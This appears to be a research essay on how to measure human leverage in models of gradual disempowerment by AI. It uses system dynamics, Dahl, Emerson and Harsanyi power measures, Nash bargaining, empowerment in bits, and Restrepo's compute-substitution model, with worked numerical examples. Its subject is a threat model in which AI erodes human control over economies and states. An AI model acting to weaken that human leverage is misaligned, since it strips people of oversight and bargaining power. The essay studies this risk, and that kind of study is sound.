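# Human Leverage over Economies and States: How to Define It in Models of Gradual Disempowerment

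## Stocks, flows and the idea of gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over economies, states and culture as artificial intelligence takes over the roles people now play. It could happen without a sudden takeover or an AI system that seeks power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and by October 2026 CBS News had brought it to a general audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026).

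Much of the writing on gradual disempowerment relies on words rather than formal models. To model how fast human influence declines, or whether it can recover, researchers must first decide what quantity represents influence and what units to measure it in. This section sets out the gradual disempowerment argument, then explains the difficulty using terms from system dynamics, a method for simulating how quantities build up and run down over time.

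### Why economies and states serve people

Large systems such as markets and governments give people much of what they want, though nothing about these systems guarantees it. Kulveit and colleagues attribute this result to two mechanisms. People steer the systems explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose one product over another. They also steer them implicitly, often without trying, because economies depend on their labor and states depend on them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that ruins its workers soon has little revenue, and one that antagonizes its army may not last. The implicit mechanism may be more important, and it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

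The American economy still depends heavily on people. Consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of GDP, and labor has received around 60 percent of GDP for over a century. Consumer spending and labor income depend on each other, since consumers have money to spend mainly because they can do work that somebody will pay for.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the rest to people. AI could substitute for human thinking in nearly all work, and firms that insist on human oversight may lose to firms that do not. Wages would then provide less income, and household spending would fall with them unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale. States would come to depend on taxes from AI profits. Automated police and armies would remove the long-standing check that human soldiers can refuse orders. Explicit mechanisms of human control would weaken too, since a strike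 does little harm to a company that can run on AI workers.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the systems will correct each other, with the state reining in the market and voters reining in the state, because influence runs in both directions. A company that grows rich by replacing people, for example, can spend the money on lobbying. Redistribution does not restore people's former leverage either. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, household spending recovers, but people now depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depends on them for revenue.

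The closest historical parallel is the rentier state, which is funded mainly by outside income such as oil revenue and so can be less responsive to its citizens. The argument relies heavily on this analogy. If nobody has seen a society without the implicit mechanism, nobody has seen what happens when a society loses it. A skeptic can accept all the claims about automation and still hold that voters will use the vote to protect themselves for as long as they have it. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether the explicit mechanisms can work without the implicit one.

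### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth and may well grow richer, but their share of economic decisions shrinks. Elections continue and public services may even improve, but citizens have less and less effect on what the government does. In absolute disempowerment, which is worse, people struggle to meet basic needs inside a wealthy economy, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, or because nobody finds it profitable to maintain the supply chains that humans need to survive. The state then treats its population as a nuisance to manage.

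The two degrees call for different variables. Suppose households spend 60 of the 100 units an economy produces, and some decades later 90 of 900. Their spending has risen by half, but their share has fallen from 60 percent to 10. Whether a modeler reports progress or a collapse from these data depends on which variable the modeler tracks.

Kulveit and colleagues recognize that measurement is a problem and propose a long list of indicators. It includes labor's share of GDP, a separate AI share, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation as a rough proxy for whether people can still understand it. The indicators have no common unit, and the paper leaves open where the tipping points lie, meaning the levels beyond which a loss no longer reverses by itself. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026)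 calls for a formal framework to define the concept clearly, even for military AI alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) does offer measurements, but they cover how conversations with chatbots affect their users, not a population's hold over its government.

### A savings account

System dynamics rests on a distinction that most people know from their bank. The balance of a savings account is a stock: a quantity that accumulates and persists. Deposits and withdrawals are flows, the rates that fill and drain it. Sterman (2009), in *Stocks and Flows*, gives the general rule:

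Stock now = starting stock + accumulated (inflow − outflow)

or, in the notation of calculus,

S(t) = S(t₀) + ∫ [inflow(s) − outflow(s)] ds, with s running from t₀ to t.

An account that starts at $1,000, with deposits of $300 a month and withdrawals of $250, holds $1,600 after a year. If deposits then fall to $260, the balance still rises by $10 a month, because deposits exceed withdrawals. People often get this wrong. Sterman's *Does formal system dynamics training improve people's understanding of accumulation?* starts from earlier evidence that even highly educated adults tend to expect a system's output to move with its input. Someone making the same mistake would conclude from a drop in union recruitment that unions are shrinking, when they may still be growing.

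The account also has auxiliary variables, which depend only on the current stocks and flows. One is the number of months the savings would last. If the owner has $1,600 and needs $250 a month, they would last 6.4 months. If her rent goes up and she now needs $500 a month, that drops to 3.2 months the same day, even though the balance is still $1,600.

Loops arise when a stock affects its own flows. The bank pays interest in proportion to the balance, so a larger balance earns more interest and grows further, which is a reinforcing loop. If a larger balance makes the owner feel well off and spend more, her withdrawals pull the balance back down, which is a balancing loop. Loops usually involve delays too. The owner reads her statement once a month, so in between she bases her spending on an old figure.

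Stocks give a system its inertia. The United States banned lead paint in 1978, but Sterman points out that the lead already on the walls of old housing stayed there. He also insists that only flows can change a stock, a rule that beginners break. Extra staff at a repair shop shorten the queue only by raising the rate at which customers leave it. A model of gradual disempowerment therefore cannot have an arrow straight from "AI capability" to "human influence". The modeler has to name the flow that AI speeds up or slows down, such as the number of members who leave a union each year.

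### Frozen time and matching units

Sterman's first test for a stock is to imagine a snapshot of the system with time stopped. Anything one could still count or measure is a candidate, which includes a bank balance but not the rate of deposits. Intangible things can also be stocks. A manager's belief about next month's orders is one, because she holds it until something changes her mind.

The snapshot test separates stocks from flows, but it can mistake an auxiliary variable for a stock. Food per person still has a value when time is frozen (the food divided by the people), yet it accumulates nothing. Hayward, Jeffs and colleagues (2014), in *Model Building with Soft Variables*, therefore also ask whether a quantity has memory, meaning that its old value would linger if its causes changed overnight, rather than jump to a new one. Ford (2019), in *A system dynamics glossary*, makes the same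 distinction, since an auxiliary can change its value instantaneously.

The second test is whether the units match. A flow must have the units of its stock divided by time, so a stock of members changes in members per year, and both sides of every equation must have the same units. The sentence "human influence falls each year in proportion to AI capability" fails this test. Its left side is in units of influence per year, though influence has no defined unit, and its right side is in units of capability. A modeler can always make the units match by adding a coefficient, "influence lost per unit of capability per year". But nobody can observe that coefficient, so influence is still undefined and the problem is harder to notice.

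A modeller can also pass the unit test without learning anything by declaring every variable dimensionless. McLucas's *Incorporating Soft Variables Into System Dynamics Models* describes a training simulator for managers with about 60 variables, of which about 20 were soft, meaning that there was no established way to measure them. One of its equations set an organization's performance equal to its staff's qualifications multiplied by their motivation. The conference accepted the paper after peer review.

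### Why a ranking cannot accumulate

The equation for a stock adds and subtracts quantities, so some sensible descriptions of influence can't be used in it. Hayward and colleagues list four kinds of scale. A nominal scale only names categories, and an ordinal scale puts them in order. An interval scale fixes the distance between values, so that differences can be added, and a ratio scale also makes multiples meaningful. A stock must be measured on at least an interval scale.

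A ranking of human influence shows the direction of a change but not its size. If an expert panel rates a population's influence as high, then medium a decade later, then low a decade after that, coding the ratings as 3, 2 and 1 makes the decline steady. Coding them as 10, 2 and 1 preserves the order equally well but puts almost all of the decline in the first decade. Averages also depend on the coding. If one country falls from high to medium while another rises from low to medium, their average stays at 2 under the first coding but drops from 5.5 to 2 under the second. A ranking can persist for forty years, so it has a kind of memory, but a modeler who needs the size of a change has to assume it or measure something else.

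This is no reason to leave out variables that are hard to measure. McLucas quotes Jay Forrester, the engineer who originated the field's diagrams, as saying that omitting a variable amounts to giving it zero effect, "probably the only value that is known to be wrong". On the other side, *Qualitative Modelling in System Dynamics* cautions that quantifying beyond reasonable limits may be unwise. The deciding factor seems to be whether anything fixes the variable's scale. Hayward and colleagues extended a model of riots, in which rioters recruit others much as an infection spreads, by adding the rioters' enthusiasm, with effects on a scale from 0 to 1. Enthusiasm grows with the size of the riot and the strength of its cause, falls as arrests mount, and changes how fast the riot recruits. Hayward's team could then compare the model with historical records.

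In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also put human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but they acknowledge that the scale only indicates direction, is not calibrated, and leaves open how influence is distributed among people. The scale is harmless as shorthand, but nobody could simulate it because nothing specifies what would move agency from 0.6 to 0.5.

### Five candidates for one box

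Leverage here means people's ability to change what an economy or state does by acting, or by withholding something it needs. In system dynamics the word has another meaning. Meadows, in *Leverage Points*, defines a leverage point as a place in a complex system where a small shift can produce big changes. *Places to Intervene in a System* (1999) ranks twelve of them, from constants and parameters at the weak end, through the size of buffers, to the system's goal and mindset near the strong end. A leverage point is a location in the system, and anyone who can reach it can use it. A lone official who rewrites a crucial rule may therefore have found a leverage point without having any hold over the state that employs her. Dockworkers who can close a port have leverage whether or not they have found such a point.

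Five quantities could stand for leverage in a model:

- Dependence on human labor is the extent to which output relies on work that people do.
- Consumer demand is the part of the economy that answers to household spending.
- The tax base, in the sense that matters here, is how far the state relies on taxing its people.
- Votes are formal rights to take part in a decision, such as the choice of a government.
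- The capacity to refuse together is people's ability to withhold work, money, obedience or service at the same time.

The components of human leverage have different units, and not all of them are stocks. Adding them up would require a common measure. One option is withdrawal loss, which is what the other side loses if people stop supplying something and it has to use the best available substitute. A few published models contain equations for human capacity, but a diagram with a box marked "human influence" usually has no equations, units or common measure to define it.

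Treating human leverage as a single stock causes trouble when its components move in opposite directions. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which people keep their voting rights while actual power moves elsewhere. The stock stays full if it measures votes, but may be nearly empty if it measures the tax base. The same paper describes a reinforcing loop in which delegation to AI wears down human capacity until people can no longer contest anything. The loop sounds plausible, but without a definition of leverage we can't tell how fast it runs or whether some balancing loop would stop it.

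A second box, "AI influence", makes the problem worse if a pipe connects the two. Material in a stock-and-flow diagram is conserved, so whatever leaves the first box arrives in the second. Shares behave this way because they must sum to 100 percent, but levels need not. In the example of the growing economy, households commanded more in absolute terms while their share collapsed. A modeler who draws the pipe therefore treats influence as a share, even without intending to.

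The choice also affects the most serious claim in the argument, that the loss of leverage would be effectively irreversible. Suppose AI systems take over a port for ten years and then fail for good. If leverage is the port's dependence on dockworkers, it returns as soon as ships start to queue. If leverage is union membership, which has meanwhile fallen from 10,000 to 2,000, it takes twenty years to recover at a net gain of 400 members a year. For the loss to be permanent, the model would need something more, such as a feedback loop that keeps the inflow shut off, and whether it contains one depends on what its author treats as the stock.

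## Measuring power as the cost of withdrawal

The idea of withdrawal loss comes from a debate among political scientists, sociologists and economists in the 1950s and 1960s about how to measure power. They wanted a number for comparing one person's power with another's, or the same person's power at two dates. A modeler of gradual disempowerment wants the same thing for whole populations and faces the same obstacles.

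### A change in probability

In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed in *The Concept of Power* that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. By this definition, a man on a street corner who commands drivers to keep to the right has no power over them if they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who waves traffic down a side street does have power over the drivers, because he changes what they do.

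Dahl turned this into a subtraction:

M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B does the thing if A acts, and p₂ is the probability if A does nothing. Suppose a student has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, which rises to 99 in 100 once his professor threatens to fail him. The professor's power over the student's holiday reading is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. M is zero when A makes no difference and negative when A's action makes B less likely to do the thing. Dahl's example of a negative M is a son who goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay home and mow the lawn.

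The subtraction matters for gradual disempowerment because a government can keep doing what citizens want for reasons unrelated to their influence. If it would have built the same hospitals without elections, the voters' power over hospital building is zero, however good the hospitals are.

Researchers can rarely observe p₂. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by their influence over the Senate between 1946 and 1954. No systematic record existed of what each senator had done before a vote, so they used the votes themselves. A senator with no influence who always guessed which side would win and voted with it would have ranked near the top. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. Researchers face the same problem when they measure the public's power by how often policy matches public opinion, and the problem is worse if AI systems help to form those opinions.

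Dahl also doubted that anyone could add different kinds of power together. He could get ten students to come to an exam on a Friday afternoon, while the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He thought no one could say who had more power, because there was no valid way to combine the kind of behavior, the number of people and the change in probability into a single scale. M works for comparing similar cases, such as the effect of strikes on wages in two decades, but a modeler can't use it to add people's power over their employers to their power over their governments.

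### Dependence

Dahl's measure also leaves open why B gives way. The sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, answered that B depends on A. B's dependence rises with how much B wants the things that A controls, and falls as B finds other ways to get them. Emerson then set A's power over B equal to B's dependence on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

Emerson's example is two children who have only each other to play with. A third child moves into the neighborhood and befriends the first but not the second. The second child is as good a playmate as before, but because the first now has an alternative, he slowly comes to dominate the games, even if none of the three understands why. Emerson concluded that power is a property of a relation, and that "X has power" is empty unless one specifies over whom.

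An AI system that can do an employee's job has the same role as the third child. In Emerson's scheme, the employee can restore the balance in four ways. She can want the job less, find other employers, make her employer value her more, or join with other workers to deny him alternatives. Emerson gives organized labor as an example of the last. AI may help with some of these. A tenant who can get sound legal advice from a chatbot depends less on her landlord's goodwill, so AI can reduce dependence in one relation and increase it in another.

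Emerson gave only the direction of these effects and left the exact formula to empirical research. The numbers in his example of a five-member group are hypothetical. Later writers tied dependence more closely to money. Ertürk's *Asymmetric Power and Market Failure* (2016) traces unequal bargaining power to the gap between each side's best option and its second best. Its opening case is an undocumented laborer whose employer cheats him of his daily wages. The employer can keep shifting costs onto him until his next-best option becomes the better one. Their struggle over these costs wastes part of what they could have gained together.

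### What it costs to refuse

In *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining*, the economist Harsanyi (1962) argued that a measure of power like Dahl's needs to include two opportunity costs. The first is what A gives up to acquire or use its power over B. The second is what B would give up by refusing to do what A wants, which Harsanyi called the strength of A's power.

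Suppose two unions can each raise the chance of a pay increase by 0.5, one with a one-day strike and the other with a six-month strike. Dahl's M is the same for both, but the second union gives up far more. If holding out would cost the first union's employer $1 million and the second's $10,000, the first union's power is also much stronger.

When A threatens to stop supplying something to B, the strength of A's power is B's withdrawal loss. Leverage is therefore measured in whatever unit B counts its losses in. For a firm whose workers walk out or a shop whose customers stay away, that unit is money per day. A state also loses money when it loses its tax revenue, but its loss when soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd has no price.

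In *Power and Social Exchange* (1978), David Baldwin agreed with Harsanyi that costs explain why people comply. Few professors would work on an assembly line for three dollars an hour, and few would refuse a million, so it makes little sense to ask whether they are "willing" before naming the wage. But Baldwin pointed out that power has no standard measure comparable to money. A modeler who wants one figure for people's leverage over both the economy and the state has to choose an exchange rate between lost output and lost obedience, and should state it openly.

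### A firm and its workers

Withdrawal loss measures what is at stake. To find who gets what, economists commonly use John Nash's solution to bargaining between two parties. Each party has an outside option, which is what it gets if they reach no agreement. *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining* (Bishop, 1964) states Nash's solution as the settlement that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over their outside options.

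Take a firm and its workers who together produce 100 units a day. The workers could earn 10 a day elsewhere, and the firm can produce F without them. If the workers receive w, their gain is w − 10 and the firm's gain is (100 − w) − F. The product of the two is largest when the gains are equal, which gives

w = 10 + (100 − 10 − F) / 2 = 55 − F/2

Suppose a firm and its workers can produce 100 together, the workers can get 10 on their own, and the two sides split the gain from working together equally. If the firm can produce nothing alone, the gain is 90 and the workers get 55, their 10 plus half of the gain. If AI lets the firm produce 70 alone, the gain shrinks to 20 and the workers get 20. If the firm can produce 95 alone, there is no deal, because they would get 105 in total by working separately.

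| Firm's output alone | Withdrawal loss | Workers receive | Firm receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 55 | 45 |
| 70 | 30 | 20 | 80 |
| 95 | 5 | 10, elsewhere | 95, alone |

The withdrawal loss here is the output the firm loses if the workers leave, without subtracting the wages it saves. Pay is always halfway between this loss and the 10 the workers could earn elsewhere. Once the loss falls below 10, the firm lets them go.

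The workers' number, skill and will are the same in all three rows, and only the firm changes. Leverage in this sense is therefore an auxiliary variable rather than something the workers own, such as savings or a qualification. Like the port's dependence on its dockworkers, it returns if the AI breaks down, provided the workers are still there and still know the job. It also depends on how long the workers stay away, so a modeler has to specify the length of the withdrawal. A firm with no AI installed may lose 100 a day in the first week of a strike, but only 30 a day once it has put a system in place.

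Two variations show how easily other measures can mislead. In the last row the workers can still earn 10 a day elsewhere, but that figure depends on other employers, who may be installing AI too. If it falls to 1, the firm hires the workers back for 3 a day. Employment recovers completely, but pay is about a twentieth of what it was. In the second variation, AI makes the workers more productive, so that they and the firm together produce 300, while the firm alone still produces 70. The workers then get 120. Workers lose when the gap between what the firm can produce with them and without them narrows, and better AI can either narrow or widen that gap.

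The equal split is an assumption. *A Generalized Measure of Bargaining Power, with an Application to EU Law-Making* (Görlach and Motz 2023) reports that a generalized version of Nash's solution, which allows uneven splits, is by far the most common way to estimate bargaining power from data. If the workers get only a fifth of the gain, their pay starts at 28 and falls to 14, but the withdrawal loss still falls from 100 to 30. The withdrawal loss is the more robust quantity to put in a model because it doesn't depend on the split.

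The difference between the two sides' power, which Emerson called "power advantage", would miss the workers' loss in this example. After counting wages, a breakdown at the start costs the firm and the workers 45 each. When the firm can produce 70 alone, a breakdown costs them 10 each. The difference is zero both times, although the workers have lost most of their pay. Emerson insisted that balance does not cancel power, and he used the average of the two dependencies as a separate measure of how tightly a relation binds the parties. Here that average falls from 45 to 10. Baldwin objected to defining power as an imbalance for a similar reason, since it would imply that the United States and the Soviet Union, each deterring the other with nuclear weapons, had no power over each other.

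The firm may also change its outside option on purpose. Nash's original model takes as given what each side gets without an agreement, but Rausser and Swinnen (2011) point out in *The Harsanyi Solution to the Bargaining Problem* that in many real cases the parties choose their own threats, and that Nash modeled this in 1953. Suppose the firm spends 20 a day to keep an AI system on standby that could produce 70 a day. Even if the firm never switches the system on, the workers' pay falls from 55 to 20, and the firm keeps 60 after paying for the system, up from 45. The firm still produces 100 a day but wastes 20 of it on the threat. Every worker still has a job, so a count of jobs lost to AI would be zero despite the fall in pay.

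### Empowerment in bits

In computer science, Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment in 2005 as the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and the states that follow. Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, measured here in bits. Someone in a room with four doors that lead to four different rooms has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If all four doors open onto the same corridor, she has 0 bits, because her choice of door doesn't change where she ends up.

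In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to AI assistants. In their simulations, a user and a bystander walk across a grid toward their own goals while an assistant moves boxes that can block the way. They trained the assistant to raise the user's empowerment, then compared the bystander's empowerment with its level under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. They measured the information in the agents' actual behavior rather than the theoretical maximum. The bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96 percent of the generated environments, depending on the conditions, although the assistant had no aim concerning the bystander. More capable assistants did not always do more damage, and the damage depended heavily on the assistant's objective.

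Measuring empowerment in bits has an advantage over recording outcomes because it distinguishes influencing an outcome from merely receiving it. If other agents always carry the bystander to his goal, his empowerment is low because he reaches the goal whatever he does. A citizen whose government meets all her needs regardless of how she votes, works or protests is in a similar position.

The number of bits depends on how many outcomes a person can bring about, but not on how much those outcomes matter. A viewer with 1,024 television channels has 10 bits of control over her screen, while a ruler who alone decides between war and peace has 1 bit. The number also depends on how finely the modeler divides the world into states, so a population could gain bits from a wider choice of entertainment while losing every choice about its government.

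In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) studies an AI that can only give advice. He rejects empowerment for a related reason: it cannot be used to calculate how much less a person can attain than before. He instead defines a person's power as the value she can still guarantee for herself, whatever the adviser says. Applied to the firm, this measure would put the workers' power at 10 a day throughout, because they can earn that much whatever the firm does. Unlike withdrawal loss, it would not measure how badly the firm would manage without them.

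### Scales from 0 to 1

Sienicki and Sienicki avoid choosing a unit by rating human agency on an uncalibrated scale. The top of the scale is strong influence "under the chosen assessment", so its meaning depends on who does the assessing. They distinguish low agency today from a high chance of losing agency for good, and give each its own symbol. They also write down a gap between AI capabilities and human control, but add that subtracting one from the other numerically would require fixed and commensurate definitions of both, and no agreed measure of either exists.

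Görlach and Motz measure a player's power by how far a change in that player's preferences alters everyone's payoffs, compared with the case in which the player is a dictator. This gives a scale from 0 to 1 a definite meaning, because a dictator scores 1 and a player whose preferences change nothing scores 0. To show how influence differs from income, they use an example in which two players divide a cake. With probability 0.9, the first player receives all of it. Otherwise the second player proposes a split, and if the first player refuses, neither gets anything. In equilibrium the second player then keeps the whole cake. The first player can expect 90 percent of the cake on average, yet he scores 0 because the outcome would be the same even if he wanted to give it all away. People who live on generous payments from an AI-rich state could be in the same position. The measure is hard to apply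 to a whole economy because it needs a complete model of who moves when and what each player wants. Görlach and Motz could build one for European Union legislation, which has formal procedures and recorded decisions, but a whole economy has no comparable set of rules.

Oberman's model contains a scale that also has a plain meaning, and it is a stock. Reliance is the fraction of a person's behavior that follows the advice, so 0.4 means that she acts on it 40 percent of the time. It changes each round by the rule

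next reliance = (1 − d) × reliance + g × (1 − reliance)

where g is how strongly the adviser's messages build reliance and d is how fast it fades. If g is 0.10 and d is 0.02, reliance climbs from zero and levels off at about 0.83. If the messages stop building it, it drains away by 2 percent a round. As long as the adviser is able to recommend anything the person might have done anyway, higher reliance never increases what she can guarantee for herself, and usually reduces it. The rule describes one person and one adviser. Oberman calls it a caricature, chosen because it is simple enough to support proofs, and it leaves out people who use advice to form a different plan of their own.

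### Whose leverage

Any of these measures can hold steady for a population while most of its members lose all their leverage. Suppose the firm has 100 workers, each of whom could earn 0.1 a day elsewhere. It cannot produce without them, so together they receive 55, or 0.55 each. The firm then installs AI that needs only five technicians, drawn from the same workforce, and still produces 100. It still produces nothing without people, so the withdrawal loss is still 100. The five technicians bargain for just over 50 a day, about 10 each, and the other 95 workers earn their 0.1 elsewhere. Total income among the original 100 has risen from 55 to nearly 60, but 95 of them have no leverage over the firm.

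Owners raise the same question. When the workers' pay fell from 55 to 20, the firm's receipts rose from 45 to 80, and if people own the firm then people as a whole still receive 100. A model with a single variable for humanity would record no change until AI systems, or institutions that no person controls, took a share. The choice of variable therefore determines, before the simulation starts, whether the workers' loss counts as disempowerment or as a transfer of power between people. The grid experiments of Yang and colleagues have the same structure on a small scale, since the user gains while the bystander loses, and a sum over both might hide the bystander's loss.

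Adding up individuals' withdrawal losses also fails because the sum can be far below or far above the group's loss. If a firm can cover for any one absent worker, each worker's withdrawal loss is zero, though losing all of them could cost it 100 a day. If each of 100 workers is indispensable, each has a withdrawal loss of 100, and the sum is 10,000, a hundred times what the firm produces. Görlach and Motz found the first pattern in European lawmaking between 2009 and 2019. The European Commission and the Council of Ministers usually want similar things, so either one's veto is redundant as long as the other has one, and each scores low when measured alone. Measured together, their influence far exceeds that of the European Parliament, which scores highest of the three individually. A withdrawal loss should therefore be measured for a particular group, and it gives that group leverage only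 if its members can act together, which is a separate and often harder problem.

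## Labor: how much output depends on human work

When writers on gradual disempowerment say that economies depend on human labor, they usually mean withdrawal loss for all workers, or how much output would be lost if everyone stopped working. But they tend to quote labor's share of income, which measures something else. Total wages and workers' position in supply chains are also mistaken for withdrawal loss. The four measures have different units, and in one detailed model of an AI economy, total wages rise while the labor share falls to zero.

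### Units and current figures

Employees' wages and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Commerce Department data reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026). In theory, gross domestic income equals GDP, which is about $33 trillion, so American employees earn roughly $16 trillion a year in wages and benefits.

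According to Commerce Department figures, 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half of national income. In a second official series, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the labor share was 52.8 percent in the second quarter, the lowest since that series began in 1947. This series covers only nonfarm businesses, about three quarters of GDP, and counts part of self-employed people's income as pay by assuming they earn as much per hour as employees. Both figures are well below the 60 percent that Kulveit and colleagues give as the level of the past century, though some of the gap comes from what each series counts.

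The same release gives an example of wages rising while labor's share of output falls. In the year to the second quarter, hourly pay in the business sector rose 3.5 percent and hours worked rose 0.4 percent, so total pay grew by about 3.9 percent. Businesses produced 2.5 percent more and raised prices 4.7 percent, so the value of their output grew by about 7.3 percent. Labor's share probably fell again in the third quarter. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that labor costs per unit of output fell 0.7 percent, so the share shrank unless prices fell by at least as much.

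The output that an economy would lose if people stopped working can be measured in dollars per year or as a percentage of total output. No statistical agency publishes this figure, and estimating it takes a model because nobody observes the economy without its workers. A group's position in supply chains has no settled unit. Researchers compute it from input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, and express it as an index or as the amount of output elsewhere that relies on the group's work.

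### When half the workforce stops

Economists often describe an economy with a production function, a formula that gives output for any combination of inputs. A common one is

Y = K^0.4 × L^0.6

where Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and L is labor. If firms compete and pay each input what its last unit adds, workers receive 60 percent of output, the same figure as the exponent on L. Suppose half the workforce stops while the capital stays in place. Output falls to 0.5^0.6 = 0.66 of its old level, a loss of 34 percent, or about $11 trillion a year for an economy the size of the American one. With an exponent of 0.5, closer to today's labor share, the loss would be 29 percent.

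This formula multiplies its inputs, so output is zero without labor. Suppose instead that machines can do everything people do, so that output is the sum of what machines and people produce. If people contribute 10 percent of the total, output falls by 5 percent when half of them stop working and by 10 percent when all of them do.

| Part of the workforce that stops | Loss if inputs multiply, labor share 60% | Loss if inputs multiply, labor share 10% | Loss if inputs add, labor share 10% |
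|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 1% | 1% |
| 50% | 34% | 7% | 5% |
| 90% | 75% | 21% | 9% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |

The two economies with a labor share of 10 percent would look the same in the national accounts, and a small walkout would reduce their output equally. A complete walkout would ruin one and reduce the other's output by a tenth. The labor share gives a fair estimate of the loss when a few workers leave, but it can be badly wrong when most of them do. The labor share can also fall for reasons unrelated to dependence. If firms gain the power to raise prices above costs, profits take a larger share of income even though production needs as many people as before.

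### From multiplying to adding

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out when an economy would change from the multiplying kind to the adding kind. Output in his model comes from many types of work, and either people or computers can supply each type:

work done = human labor + compute / α

Compute is the number of calculations per second that the economy's computers can perform, and α is the amount of compute needed to do one person's work. While α is infinite, only people can do that work.

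Restrepo assumes that compute grows without limit and that better algorithms eventually achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a finite α for every type of work. For physical work, he counts the energy computers need to run machines as part of compute. He allows that a patient may prefer a human therapist, but he assumes that enough extra compute can make up for the missing human touch, so α for therapy is high but finite.

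Restrepo then divides work into two types. Bottleneck work must expand, or become ever more valuable, for output to keep growing. Likely examples are producing food and energy, running deliveries and keeping order. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level while the rest of the economy grows, without its price rising excessively. He suggests crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps the work of academic economists as examples.

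In the long run, compute takes on all the bottleneck work. Suppose people alone ran the power grid while computers did everything else. As compute grew, the amount of grid work would stay fixed, so an extra hour of it would become more valuable, until it was worth using some compute on the grid too. Compute may never be used for hotel work or pottery, because the value of that work may never rise enough to justify it.

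Once compute does some of every bottleneck job, a person who does one unit of work frees α units of compute for use elsewhere, and so adds exactly as much to output as α more units of compute would. Total output becomes

output = A × (compute + people's work measured in compute)

where A is the output that one unit of compute yields. A further term covers supplementary jobs that only people do, but it has an upper limit, so it matters less and less as compute grows. Firms pay each worker A times the compute needed to replicate the most demanding work that the worker can do. People in supplementary jobs earn less than that, since otherwise firms would automate those jobs as well.

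Labor's share of output can then be no larger than people's share of all computing capacity, counting brains as computers. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 calculations per second for one brain and 10^21 for all of today's computers. On those numbers, eight billion brains have between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of today's computers, and machine capacity would have to double 16 to 23 times to match them. After that, each further doubling would roughly halve the human share. He also cites a possible long-run machine capacity of 10^54, which would make the combined capacity of all human brains negligible.

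### Total wages rise while the labor share disappears

A small economy can illustrate Restrepo's results. It has 80 builders and 20 engineers who cannot do each other's jobs, and its output is the square root of the product of building and engineering work. Without computers it produces √(80 × 20) = 40, all of which goes to workers. Each builder earns 0.25 and each engineer earns 1, because engineers are scarce. After AGI arrives, one unit of compute can do one person's work in either job. Once there are at least 60 units of compute, firms can divide the work evenly between building and engineering, and output is half the combined number of compute units and people.

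| Compute | Output | Total wages | Labor share | Output lost if half of each group stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 100% | 20 (50%) |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 25 (25%) |
| 900 | 500 | 50 | 10% | 25 (5%) |
| 9,900 | 5,000 | 50 | 1% | 25 (0.5%) |

Total wages rise from 40 to 50 and stay there while the labor share falls toward zero, so these two measures of labor's leverage move in opposite directions. The total also doesn't show that the builders' pay doubles to 0.5 while the engineers' pay falls by half.

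Restrepo uses a thought experiment to prove that total wages can't fall below their pre-AGI level. A small, representative group of workers moves to a zone without AGI, where they produce what they produced before. If they could make more there than they add to the AGI economy, moving them would raise total output. But a competitive economy already arranges its workers to produce as much as possible, so the move can't raise output, and workers in the AGI economy must earn at least as much as before. The argument depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs land or energy, it has to compete with the AGI economy for them.

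Whether withdrawal loss rises or falls also depends on how the modeler expresses it. When half the people stop working, the loss rises from 20 to 25 in units of output but falls from 50 to 0.5 as a percentage of output. Subtracting the wages that employers save resolves this ambiguity in this model. If everyone stops working in any of the last three rows, output falls by 50, which is exactly what employers were paying in wages, so the owners of compute lose nothing. With K^0.4 × L^0.6, the owners would lose the entire 40 percent of output that they used to receive. Workers in Restrepo's economy can therefore earn more than earlier generations did but cannot hurt their employers by leaving.

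Wages may not reach that point smoothly. If compute is the constraint on automation, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If algorithms are the constraint, a breakthrough can automate a job suddenly. People with a skill that computers still lack may earn a large premium for a while, because only they can do a bottleneck job. Once computers can do the last task that needs that skill, these workers' pay drops to the cost of the compute that replaces them. Leverage would thus concentrate in fewer and fewer people before it disappeared.

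### Objections to Restrepo's model

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, accept much of the argument but doubt several of its assumptions. One doubt concerns work that people value because a person does it. Nobody would watch computers compete in place of athletes, however much compute they used. They add that this may not matter for growth, since output can grow without limit as long as computers can do enough of the other work. Athletes might then keep their jobs but have no leverage over the economy, because the rest of it would keep running if they stopped working.

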